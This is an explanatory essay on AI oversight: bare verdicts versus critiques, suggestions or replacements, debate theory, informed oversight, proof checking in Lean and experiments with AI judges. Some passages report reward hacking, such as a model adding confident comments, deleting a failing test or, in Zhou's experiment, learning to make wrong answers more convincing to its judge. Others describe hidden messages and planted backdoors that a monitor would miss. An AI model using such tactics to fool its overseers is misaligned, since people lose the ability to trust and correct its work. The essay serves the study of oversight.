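# Should AI overseers only judge outputs, or also propose alternatives?

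## What an overseer can be asked to do

Oversight of an AI system, the overseen system, means checking what it produces or proposes to do, and acting on the result. The overseer may be a person, such as a programmer who reads code before a company ships it, or a second AI model. People used to do much of this checking, but there is now too much for them to check. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI say they trained a model to review AI-written code because the volume of it is growing.

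Oversight is difficult because of the volume of output, and also because a model may become better at a task than whoever checks it. Supervision in the second case is usually called scalable oversight, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) describes as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Designers of such a system have to decide how much the overseer should contribute. It might only accept or reject outputs, or it might also explain what is wrong, propose a fix, or replace the output with its own.

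### One patch, five roles

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding model for a function that computes a product's average rating. The model submits a patch, a proposed change to the shop's code, that adds up the customers' ratings and divides by the number of ratings. This works for every product that has a rating, but when a new product has none, the function divides by zero and the product's page crashes.

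An overseer that has noticed the fault could respond in any of these ways:

| Role | What the overseer hands over | Who decides what the shop uses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Reject", or "3 out of 10", or "the other patch is better" | The overseer rules on this patch; the author decides what to try next |
| Critique | "This divides by zero when a product has no reviews." | The author who revises, or a judge who reads the critique |
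| Verdict checked against a private answer | "Reject", after comparing the patch with a solution of its own that nobody else will use | The same as for a verdict |
| Suggested alternative | "Show 'no rating yet' when the list is empty", perhaps with the code | The author, who may refuse |
| Replacement | A rewritten function, which goes straight into the shop's code | The overseer |

A bare verdict doesn't tell the overseen system what went wrong. After a rejection, the system can look for the fault unaided or simply try again. Asking it for a fresh attempt without explaining the fault is called resampling. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple version, in which a model keeps producing solutions until a checker accepts one.

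It is hard to measure how much an explanation helps a model, because a model that receives a critique also gets another attempt. If an overseer points out that a patch fails on empty lists and the next patch handles them, the critique may have helped, or the model might have fixed the problem anyway. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) designed the experiments in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* to address this ambiguity. In some runs they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a detailed account of its error, and in others they told it only that its answer was wrong. In a further set they asked the original question again, with no record of the earlier attempts.

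Critique requires the overseer to describe a fault, which is a separate skill from noticing one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models separately to answer yes or no to whether a summary contained flaws and to write out a flaw. They wanted to know whether a model might recognise a bad answer without being able to say what was wrong with it. A critique need not include a remedy. For example, a critique that points out a division by zero leaves open whether the page should show a zero, a blank or a message.

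When the overseer's answer is private, everyone else still sees only a verdict. The overseer first writes its own function, or at least works out what the function should return for a few inputs, including the empty list. It reads the patch only after that, and compares the two. This order is meant to prevent anchoring, in which seeing an answer sways the judge's own reasoning. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes between a judge that scores the answer in front of it, one that must commit to its own answer first, and one that solves the problem blind.

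The comparison is easy for school arithmetic, where two final answers either match or don't. It is harder for code, where different results can both be acceptable. If the private function returns zero for an unreviewed product and the patch returns a blank, both may suit the shop, but an overseer that requires a match will reject the patch.

An overseer that suggests an alternative offers its own solution but lets the author decide whether to use it. Code review among people often works this way. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, reviewers can comment on particular lines or suggest an exact edit that the author can apply with one click, as GitHub's *Giving reviews* explains. Google's *How to write code review comments* makes the developer generally responsible for fixing the code, partly because the developer is closer to it than the reviewer is, but acknowledges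 that direct suggestions or even finished code sometimes help more. In the shop, the author may know that another part of the site expects a number and would fail on the words "no rating yet". Being able to refuse the suggestion lets the author act on that knowledge, though it also lets a stubborn author keep the bug.

When an overseer replaces the author's work, the author can no longer refuse the overseer's version. The overseer has become the author of the function that is deployed, so a mistake in it reaches customers unless somebody else checks it. Auditors have a similar worry about designing a remedy that they must later judge.

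Published work often blurs these distinctions. In *CriticEval*, a benchmark of models' ability to criticise, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count bare scores and preferences as critiques, expect good feedback to include suggestions, and treat rewriting the answer as another form of critique. A finding that "critique helps" may therefore concern almost any row of the table, and readers can tell which only by checking what the overseer produced.

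### Who reads a critique

An author who will revise the work and a judge who must decide whether to accept it need different things from the same critique.

An overseer may only need to give the author of a rating function a hint. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a weak model comment on a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revises. Jin and colleagues don't require the weak model to solve the task, find every error or lay out a plan, but they do require that its critique not mislead. The comment could simply be that a boundary case needs checking, and a competent author of the rating function could probably work out the rest.

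A critique like "Check the boundary cases" is much less useful to a judge who can't tell which boundary case matters. A judge needs a claim specific enough to confirm, such as that the function crashes on an empty list. Saunders and colleagues gave critiques both to human evaluators looking for flaws in summaries and to the model, so that it could improve its own summary.

The damage a false critique does also depends on whether it goes to the author or to a judge. A capable author can ignore it, or can break a correct patch trying to comply. A judge who believes it rejects a correct patch.

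### Training, review and live approval

Developers put overseers to work at three points, and the cost of a mistake differs at each.

During training, the overseer grades a model's attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly graded attempts more likely. No shop will run the patches the model writes at this stage, but the changes to the model last, so an error the overseer makes consistently can become part of how the model behaves.

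Review before release comes after someone has written the work and before anyone relies on it. There is time for a second draft, so all five roles are available. A verdict at this stage may be advisory or binding. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* notes that a project's administrators can require approval before a change is merged.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that one checker should not serve for both training and review. Over-sensitivity is acceptable in a training-time checker, which can also use extra information about the task. A reviewer for working programmers has to guess their intentions, and they will stop using it if it raises too many false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer leaves comments, and the programmer decides what to do about them.

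In live approval, an overseer decides whether an action may go ahead before it happens. An AI agent, meaning a model that runs commands and uses tools by itself, may be about to test the rating function on the shop's real customer database. Somebody has to approve or deny the test first, because revising the code afterwards would not restore a deleted database. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited permissions. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request. A denial comes with a reason, and Codex then looks for a safer route or stops to ask the user. The reviewing agent thus gives a verdict and a critique, and leaves the choice of another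 course to Codex or the user.

### Measuring an overseer's mistakes

An overseer can go wrong by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two errors. Lu and colleagues use the true-positive rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. An overseer that accepts everything scores 100% on both, so neither rate means much alone.

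"Positive" here means "accepted". Programmers looking for bugs often use it to mean the opposite, so their false positives are false alarms about good code.

In an invented example, an overseer checks 100 patches, 80 of which are correct. It accepts 72 of the correct patches and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, for a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 25%. About 94% of the 77 patches it accepts are correct, up from 80% before the check. Lu and colleagues call this improvement the verifier gain. If the work is harder and only 20 patches in 100 are correct, the same overseer, at the same rates, accepts 18 correct patches and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of what it approves is broken. How far to trust an approval therefore depends on how often the overseen system is right, as well as on the overseer's error rates.

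A sound verifier is a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. Stechly and colleagues used several. One checked solutions to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, by calculating the proposed expression. Another checked every link in a coloured network and rejected the colouring if any link had the same colour at both ends.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) adds two requirements for a checker used to guide training: running it must take far less work than producing an answer, and it must hold up against a model trained to fool it. According to the paper, checkers that meet all the requirements exist only in formal domains such as mathematical proof, program execution and the rules of games. Even there, the guarantee covers only what the checker examines. For example, if every test supplies at least one review, the shop's faulty function will always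 pass.

### Unequal abilities

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers to a task and how well the same model produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that does better when asked whether Paris is the capital of France than when asked to name the capital. The paper distinguishes such factual gaps from computational ones, where a solution is hard to find but easy to test, and from aesthetic ones, such as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it. Whether checking is generally easier than answering is disputed.

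Researchers also measure this gap in ways that point in opposite directions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the improvement that comes from filtering a model's outputs by a checker's scores:

gap = average quality after filtering − average quality before filtering

If filtering raises the share of right answers from 60% to 70%, the gap is ten points, and a bigger gap means a more useful checker. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same name for how far a checker falls short of picking a right answer whenever the model produces one. If at least one of a model's ten attempts is right on 90% of problems, and the checker picks a right one on 70% of problems, this second gap is twenty points, and a bigger gap means a worse checker.

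The capability gap is how far the overseen system's ability on a task exceeds the overseer's. Engels treats oversight as a game between players with chess-style ratings and estimates the overseer's chance of success from the difference in ratings. A model can be better at checking answers than at producing them and still face a system so much more capable that its checks are worthless.

Training can also push a model toward reward hacking, which means scoring well with the overseer without doing what the overseer's designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring is flawed. If a reviewer gives higher marks to code with confident comments, a model can score higher by adding such comments without fixing the division by zero. In the second, the training environment leaves a loophole. For example, the model might delete the test that uses an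 empty list.

Suppose the coding model improves until it no longer makes mistakes as plain as dividing by zero. Its remaining errors will be fewer but probably subtler, as Song and colleagues point out about models that are already nearly always right. The overseer may miss these errors, or notice something odd but accept a plausible explanation for it. It may also reject the patch and propose a worse one.

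These failures don't always occur together. An overseer can be right that a patch is broken but not know how to fix it, in which case its verdicts stay useful after its replacements have started to do harm. An overseer that can no longer tell good patches from bad may still ask the question that leads a stronger author to the fault. Each role should therefore be assessed separately, by checking whether, for a given task and capability gap, the overseer's contribution makes the final output better than it would have been with no overseer or with resampling alone.

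## Theoretical arguments about judging, criticising and replacing answers

A programmer can sometimes tell whether a patch works even if they couldn't have written it. Computer science has a formal version of this idea, which theorists of AI oversight have used to compare overseers who answer questions themselves, judge answers, or judge answers after hearing criticism of them.

### Finding, checking and criticising

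A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every town on a map exactly once and returns to its starting point. No known method of finding one is fast on every large map, but anyone can check a proposed route by following the roads and ticking off the towns.

Computer scientists group problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence (such as the route) that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

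Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, applied these classes to oversight. They represented the human overseer as a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and put no limit on the model's computing power. By itself, H can solve only problems in P. If the model proposes an answer and H checks it, together they can solve problems in NP.

A critic lets the overseer judge even more kinds of answers. Suppose the online shop wants a rating function that never crashes on any list of ratings. The overseer can't try every list, but a critic needs to supply only one that crashes the function, such as the empty list, and the overseer can then run the function on it. An answer is then good if the overseer would still accept it after any objection y that a critic could raise.

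Objections can be misleading too, so the author may need to reply and the critic to respond. Irving and colleagues call this exchange a debate. Two models take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

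| What the limited overseer does | Condition for a "yes" (∃ = "there is", ∀ = "for every") | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P |
| Checks a proposed answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Checks an answer after hearing a critic | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Judges a long debate | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues illustrate the last row with prime numbers. Suppose a judge wants to know how many primes there are below a billion but has time to test only one number. One debater, Alice, states a total and a count for each half of the range, and the judge confirms that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. *Debate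 is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can settle, about log n queries are enough for an input of size n, so squaring the size of the input only doubles the number of queries.

Saunders and colleagues, who used the same analogy in their critique experiments, also applied it to overseers who edit answers. An editor has to supply the answer, so they see no clear way for training on human edits to get beyond P. They expect the method to become less useful as models become more powerful, although it may work very well while the bottleneck is the model's computing power rather than the human's. By this reasoning, a weak overseer accomplishes more by judging an answer than by rewriting it, and more still by judging critiques.

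### Where the analogy may fail

Irving and colleagues describe these arguments as "analogies only", and there are several reasons to agree. Complexity classes describe how the hardest cases of a problem grow as the input gets longer. A language model faces tasks of limited length, many of which resemble its training data, and it may find good routes on most of the maps that drivers use. A human overseer may be unable to follow a polynomial-time check that runs to ten thousand steps. People also sometimes misread lines, which H never does.

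The debaters in the theory play perfectly, but a real critic might not think of the empty list. A critic can also know that a claim is false and be unable to prove it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, discusses a debater who falsely claims that a large number is prime. The opponent can use fast statistical tests to find out that the claim is wrong, but refuting it in the debate would mean finding a divisor, which is much harder. Leike replies that people can learn how the tests work and accept the result as evidence, but he admits that there may be no such explanation for other tasks.

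Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiments. Saunders and colleagues ran a small test of a two-step version of debate, using pairs of summaries in which one was honest and the other deliberately misleading. Their largest model identified the honest summary less accurately when it relied on how helpful a critique looked than when it scored each summary for flaws. Generating more critiques and keeping the best one narrowed the gap but did not close it. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the scoring of critiques favoured nitpicks over serious faults.

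### Leike's case that checking is easier

Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most of ordinary life and in formal problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in. Buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers assess staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

The most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, by Leike's estimate, and reviewing one takes about 12. Yet in an experiment, the reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence of accurate reviewing than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

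Leike also lists exceptions to the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given signature is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check the contents without a laboratory, and poor products flood that market. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike nevertheless extended the claim to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. This research often has no known right answer to check against. Alibaba's Qwen team, by contrast, argues that judging is becoming harder than producing.

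**Open-ended work.** The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, is less confident about open-ended research. Some work improves a number that anyone can check. In ordinary experimental science, people have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can evaluate an argument only by thinking about it and arguing further. People have done this for centuries and still disagree, so Carlsmith doubts that their verdicts are reliable.

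Leike replies that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, it would be a problem for human researchers too, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it. This shows that everybody needs evaluation to work, but not that it does. Carlsmith's more practical answer is to automate experimental research first, where judgments are more trustworthy, and use it to test and improve ways of overseeing conceptual research. He also points out that people who assess a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, which they may not have with an AI system.

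Reviewers can miss flaws that nobody thinks to look for. Leike gives the example of a hidden weakness that an attacker can plant in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would read the training code and approve it.

A critic may help here even if it learned from people who don't know about the flaw either. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that no human has discovered. A model trained on human verdicts of "secure" or "insecure" would learn to approve code that contains it, but a model trained to write critiques that people can confirm might point out the hole, because a programmer could recognise the danger once shown it. The critic still has to find the hole and explain it. In the 2024 talk, Leike proposes that researchers measure how often overseers miss flaws by planting some deliberately, but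 warns that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

Leike also concedes that if a reviewer suspects that code is malicious and so can't safely run it, writing new code from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Rice's theorem lends this some support, because it shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A reviewer who writes the replacement doesn't need to work out what the suspicious code would do.

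The complexity argument assumes that H knows what a right answer is. But the shop's owner may never have decided what the page should show for a product without reviews, and checking the page against the request can't settle that. Someone who writes an alternative has to choose between a zero, a blank and a message, and may then notice that the request doesn't say which to use.

Judging can be defended with two replies. First, people can often recognise what they want even if they couldn't have written it down. Leike cites the successful training of models to summarise text from human preferences as evidence that vague goals can still guide training. Second, people can discover what they want by hearing objections. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters recommend holidays, and the judge leans towards Bali until one of them mentions that the judge's passport won't arrive in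 time. The critique raised a requirement the judge had never listed, but left the decision to the judge. Neither reply helps if the judge and the critic both fail to see an unwanted consequence.

### When the system knows something the overseer doesn't

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, posed the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer rewards a system for good actions but the system may know something about an action that the overseer doesn't. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, explains that this can happen even if the overseer is more capable than the system, because the system may have thoughts the overseer never has while it chooses its action.

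Suppose a system solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions but submits only part of its grid. The overseer wants to reward any partial grid that can be completed. It can solve the puzzle too, but its own solution will probably differ from the system's, so comparing them reveals little. According to a comment on the Arbital entry, the overseer can easily avoid the problem in this case by rewarding the system for showing the rest of its grid.

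Judging an output is harder when the system draws a picture of a cat and the overseer wants to be sure that it contains no hidden message. Somebody who knows the code can prove that a message exists by reading it out, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The overseer therefore gains little by asking the system to justify the picture, and more by finding a critic with a reason to expose any message.

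On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano described the choice facing an overseer who has no critic and no justification they can follow. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody understands. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things that their AI could do. Replacing the design with one the overseer understands has the same drawback as refusing it, because the replacement contains nothing that only the AI knew.

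One response is to let the overseer see the system's reasoning along with its output, which works only if the overseer can interpret that reasoning. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders proposes using a method that catches forbidden actions at least occasionally, and setting a larger penalty the less often it catches them. If a forbidden action gains the system 1 point and the overseer catches it once in 1,000 times, a penalty of more than 1,000 points gives the action a negative expected reward. This assumes that the system calculates its expected reward. A system that learns from trial and error might never encounter such a rare penalty, and no penalty is large enough if the chance of detection is zero.

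Leike would reject any output the system can't justify, even though some of those outputs would be good. If a model's code relies on an unexplained intuition that some number is prime, an assistant can point out the missing evidence, and people discard the code whether or not the intuition was right. Leike thinks this loss is tolerable in alignment research, where the system doesn't have to compete in a market. A company would find it harder to accept if its competitors approved the accelerator.

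### Learning to check without learning to solve

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them, though one might well have expected otherwise in the setting they studied. If this were never possible, an overseer would always need to match the system it oversees.

A reward model is a model that scores answers. An implicit reward model takes its scores from the probabilities that a language model assigns to them:

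score(x, y) = β × ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. Raising an answer's score therefore means making the model more likely to write it, which might suggest that such a model must learn to solve problems in order to grade solutions.

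Razin and colleagues call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one. They construct a verifier for which:

chance of writing a correct answer after training ≤ chance before training × e^(δ/β)

The score depends on how much a probability has changed, not on how large it is. If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7. A model that used to write a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore become a perfect verifier and still write a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion.

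To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on descriptions of networks that contain Hamiltonian cycles. Each example paired an ordering of the network's points that formed a cycle with one that didn't. On networks it hadn't seen, the implicit reward model scored the correct ordering higher in 99.3% of pairs, averaged over three training runs. The same model never produced a correct cycle when asked to generate one, even for the networks it was trained on.

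The theorem guarantees that such a verifier exists but not that training will find it. The experiment used a problem with exact labels, which overseers of open-ended work don't have, and the model ranked two routes, whereas an overseer often has only one answer to judge. Razin and colleagues' main finding is another reason for caution, since implicit reward models rely heavily on superficial features of the wording and often did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. Still, the result removes one objection to using judges weaker than the systems they judge. A judge that must first produce its own answer loses some of this advantage, because its comparison can be no better than that answer.

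### Choosing among several attempts

An overseer whose judgement is only roughly right can still do some good by choosing among attempts. The simplest scheme is best-of-N selection, in which the system makes N attempts and the overseer keeps the one it scores highest. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* includes a formula for the benefit. It measures true quality and the overseer's score in standard deviations from their averages, and assumes that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ:

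expected quality of the chosen attempt = ρ × E[max of N]

E[max of N] is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for ten draws. If a perfect judge (ρ = 1) picks from ten attempts, the chosen answer is expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations better than the system's average attempt. The expected improvement is about 0.77 for a judge with ρ = 0.5, and zero for a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality.

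The proof splits the true quality of each attempt into ρ times its score plus a remainder that is independent of all the scores. The overseer chooses by score alone, so the chosen attempt's remainder averages zero and its true quality averages ρ times the highest score.

More attempts can make up for a worse judge, but only slowly, because the expected maximum grows like √(2 ln N). For very large N, a judge with correlation ρ needs about N^(1/ρ²) attempts to match a perfect judge who has N. With ρ = 0.5 and N = 10, solving the exact equation gives about 570 attempts. The approximation gives 10,000 because it is poor for numbers this small.

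Real judges don't follow the formula closely. In one of the paper's experiments with short computer programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect judge's result at N = 4,096. AI models judging real code did much better than the formula predicted. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.12 with quality, but they achieved 74% of a perfect judge's result at N = 32 because they were good at recognising the best attempts. A corrected version of the formula, based on how the judge ranks attempts, predicted these AI judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

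A more serious problem is that, according to the formula, more attempts always help as long as ρ is positive. In the paper's smallest test, a judge that used only surface features chose better programs as N rose to about 512 and then worse ones. With enough attempts to choose from, it repeatedly selected bad programs that it overrated, even though nobody had designed them to deceive it.

When the overseer replaces the system's answer with its own, the average quality of the result depends on the overseer's skill at the task, not on the system's attempts. In the example with ρ = 0.5 and ten attempts, the overseer's average answer would have to be 0.77 standard deviations better than the system's to match what the overseer could achieve by choosing among the attempts. An overseer weaker than the system can't do this, but its choices still improve on the system's average as long as its scores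 correlate positively with quality. If the system's errors become subtler, ρ may fall towards zero, which would shrink this benefit.

### When a replacement helps

An overseer can accept most outputs and substitute its own version only for those it rejects. Whether this helps depends on which outputs it rejects, and a few lines of algebra give the break-even point.

Let p be the share of tasks the system gets right, t the overseer's true-positive rate, f its false-positive rate, and a the accuracy of its replacements on the items it rejects.

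1. The overseer accepts a share p × t of all items that are correct.
2. It rejects p × (1 − t) that are correct and (1 − p) × (1 − f) that are wrong.
3. It replaces everything it rejected, which yields a × [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] correct items.
4. Without the overseer, the rejected items would have contributed p(1 − t) correct ones.

Replacement therefore raises overall accuracy only if

a > p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

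The right-hand side is the share of rejected items that were already correct. Take an overseer that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.3), and suppose that these rates stay fixed as the system improves:

| System's accuracy | Correct outputs rejected, per 100 tasks | Wrong outputs rejected, per 100 tasks | Accuracy that replacements must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
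| 60% | 6 | 28 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 8 | 14 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 9 | 7 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.7 | 0.93 |

Suppose an overseer passes 90% of correct outputs, replaces 70% of wrong ones, and gets half of its replacements right. If the system alone is right on 60 tasks in 100, the overseer passes 54 correct outputs and gets 17 of its 34 replacements right, for a total of 71 correct answers, 11 more than the system alone. If the system is right on 90, the same overseer passes 81 correct outputs and gets 8 of its 16 replacements right, for a total of 89, one fewer than the system alone.

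Fixed error rates are a generous assumption, because a better system may make subtler mistakes. If the overseer starts to accept 60% of them, the threshold at 90% accuracy rises from 0.56 to 0.69. The threshold also applies to the overseer's accuracy on the items it rejects, which may be lower than its overall accuracy. An overseer that rejects a correct patch because it misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its replacement.

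Replacements need higher accuracy to beat resampling. If every task were equally hard for the system and its attempts were independent, a fresh attempt at a rejected item would be right with probability p. For a system that is right 90% of the time, replacements would therefore have to be more than 90% accurate to beat a fresh attempt. In practice, rejected items tend to be harder than average, which lowers this threshold by an amount that has to be measured.

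Letting the author refuse replacements can turn the loss back into a gain. In the case where the system is right on 90 tasks in 100, suppose the overseer offers its 16 replacements as suggestions. The author rejects six of them, keeping five correct patches and one broken one. If half of the ten accepted suggestions are right, the total is 81 + 5 + 5 = 91 correct answers, compared with 90 for no overseer and 89 for forced replacement.

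## Experiments on judging, with and without the judge's own answer

Verdicts are most reliable when they come from a sound verifier, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. Lean, a proof assistant, checks proofs that have been written as code. This eases what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, however capable the author, so it can verify an argument that no person has followed. Programs that check plans against the rules of a planning puzzle are reliable for the same reason.

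In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that the cause was a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three did. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error, but Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on one. Three withdrawals in a day are little evidence of how many errors remain in the other 400 or so manuscripts without code.

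Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. A passage of the Xena post, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that 290 of OpenAI's theorems have Lean code, and that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers deals with Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so a reader who relied on the words "checked in Lean" would have trusted a claim that Lean hadn't checked.

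Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, and a model under pressure to produce accepted proofs might find another. Xena therefore recommends further tests for AI-written Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

Soundness protects only against accepting wrong answers. A proof checker can't approve a correct proof until someone formalises it, so a journal that accepted only machine-checked work would have had to set aside more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts. Most AI output has no formal version, so its judges have to rely on what they know.

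### Recognising an answer without being able to give it

A judge can check a fact without being able to state it. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. As training went on, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could tell a correct cure from a wrong one. The models consistently learned to check before learning to answer. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the ability to answer collapsed, while the ability to check declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

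Large commercial models show the same pattern on real facts that few people write about. Asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two fans disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each claim separately:

- It supports only the fan who is right 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time.
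- It supports only the fan who is wrong 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time.
- Otherwise it accepts both scores (10%) or neither (18%).

This model can usefully judge scores that it often can't recall. Giving the models more time to reason didn't close the gap between checking and answering, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to a question after a fact changed. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but when checking answers they accepted both the new answer and the old one. An overseer with this problem would approve outdated work. It would do better to answer the question itself and compare, because its own answer would be up to date.

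A judge may also be useful because it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one small open model answer questions and measured how improbable each answer was according to a second model. They scored this measure by the chance that it is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the score averaged 0.73 for the second model's measure, compared with about 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

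On MMLU, models of similar size from different developers checked each other as well as much stronger models did. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without multiple-choice options, stronger checkers did better. Pairs with a large difference in accuracy averaged 0.78, and pairs with a small difference averaged 0.59. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a peer may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it checks.

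These results don't show that a weak judge can oversee a strong system, because the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked in every pair. Models of similar size can still differ in ability. In one of the most successful pairs on MMLU, the checker was right on 72% of questions and the model it checked on 56%.

Gorbett and Jana also tried two more obvious ways of using the second model. When they asked it outright whether the answer was correct, it scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on three of their four tests, barely better than guessing, and 0.60 on the fourth. When they had the same model answer the question itself and compared the two answers, the scores were between 0.76 and 0.90.

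### What happens when a model trains against direct verdicts

Zhou studied the same contrast while training a model on the judge's verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then judged each answer, accepting or rejecting it without seeing the correct one. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like the accepted ones and less likely to write answers like the rejected ones.

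After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions and compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers. Neither the judge nor the training algorithm had access to this check. The model had to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many errors to catch.

Training that rewarded answers the judge accepted raised the acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment, Zhou used the same questions and training algorithm but rewarded correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate, so using the judge's verdicts as the reward had caused the inflation in the first experiment.

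The model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing. The judge accepted 65% of them before training and 91% afterwards. The newly accepted errors were neatly laid out, shorter on average than the earlier ones, and not padded with confident phrases, but their arithmetic was wrong.

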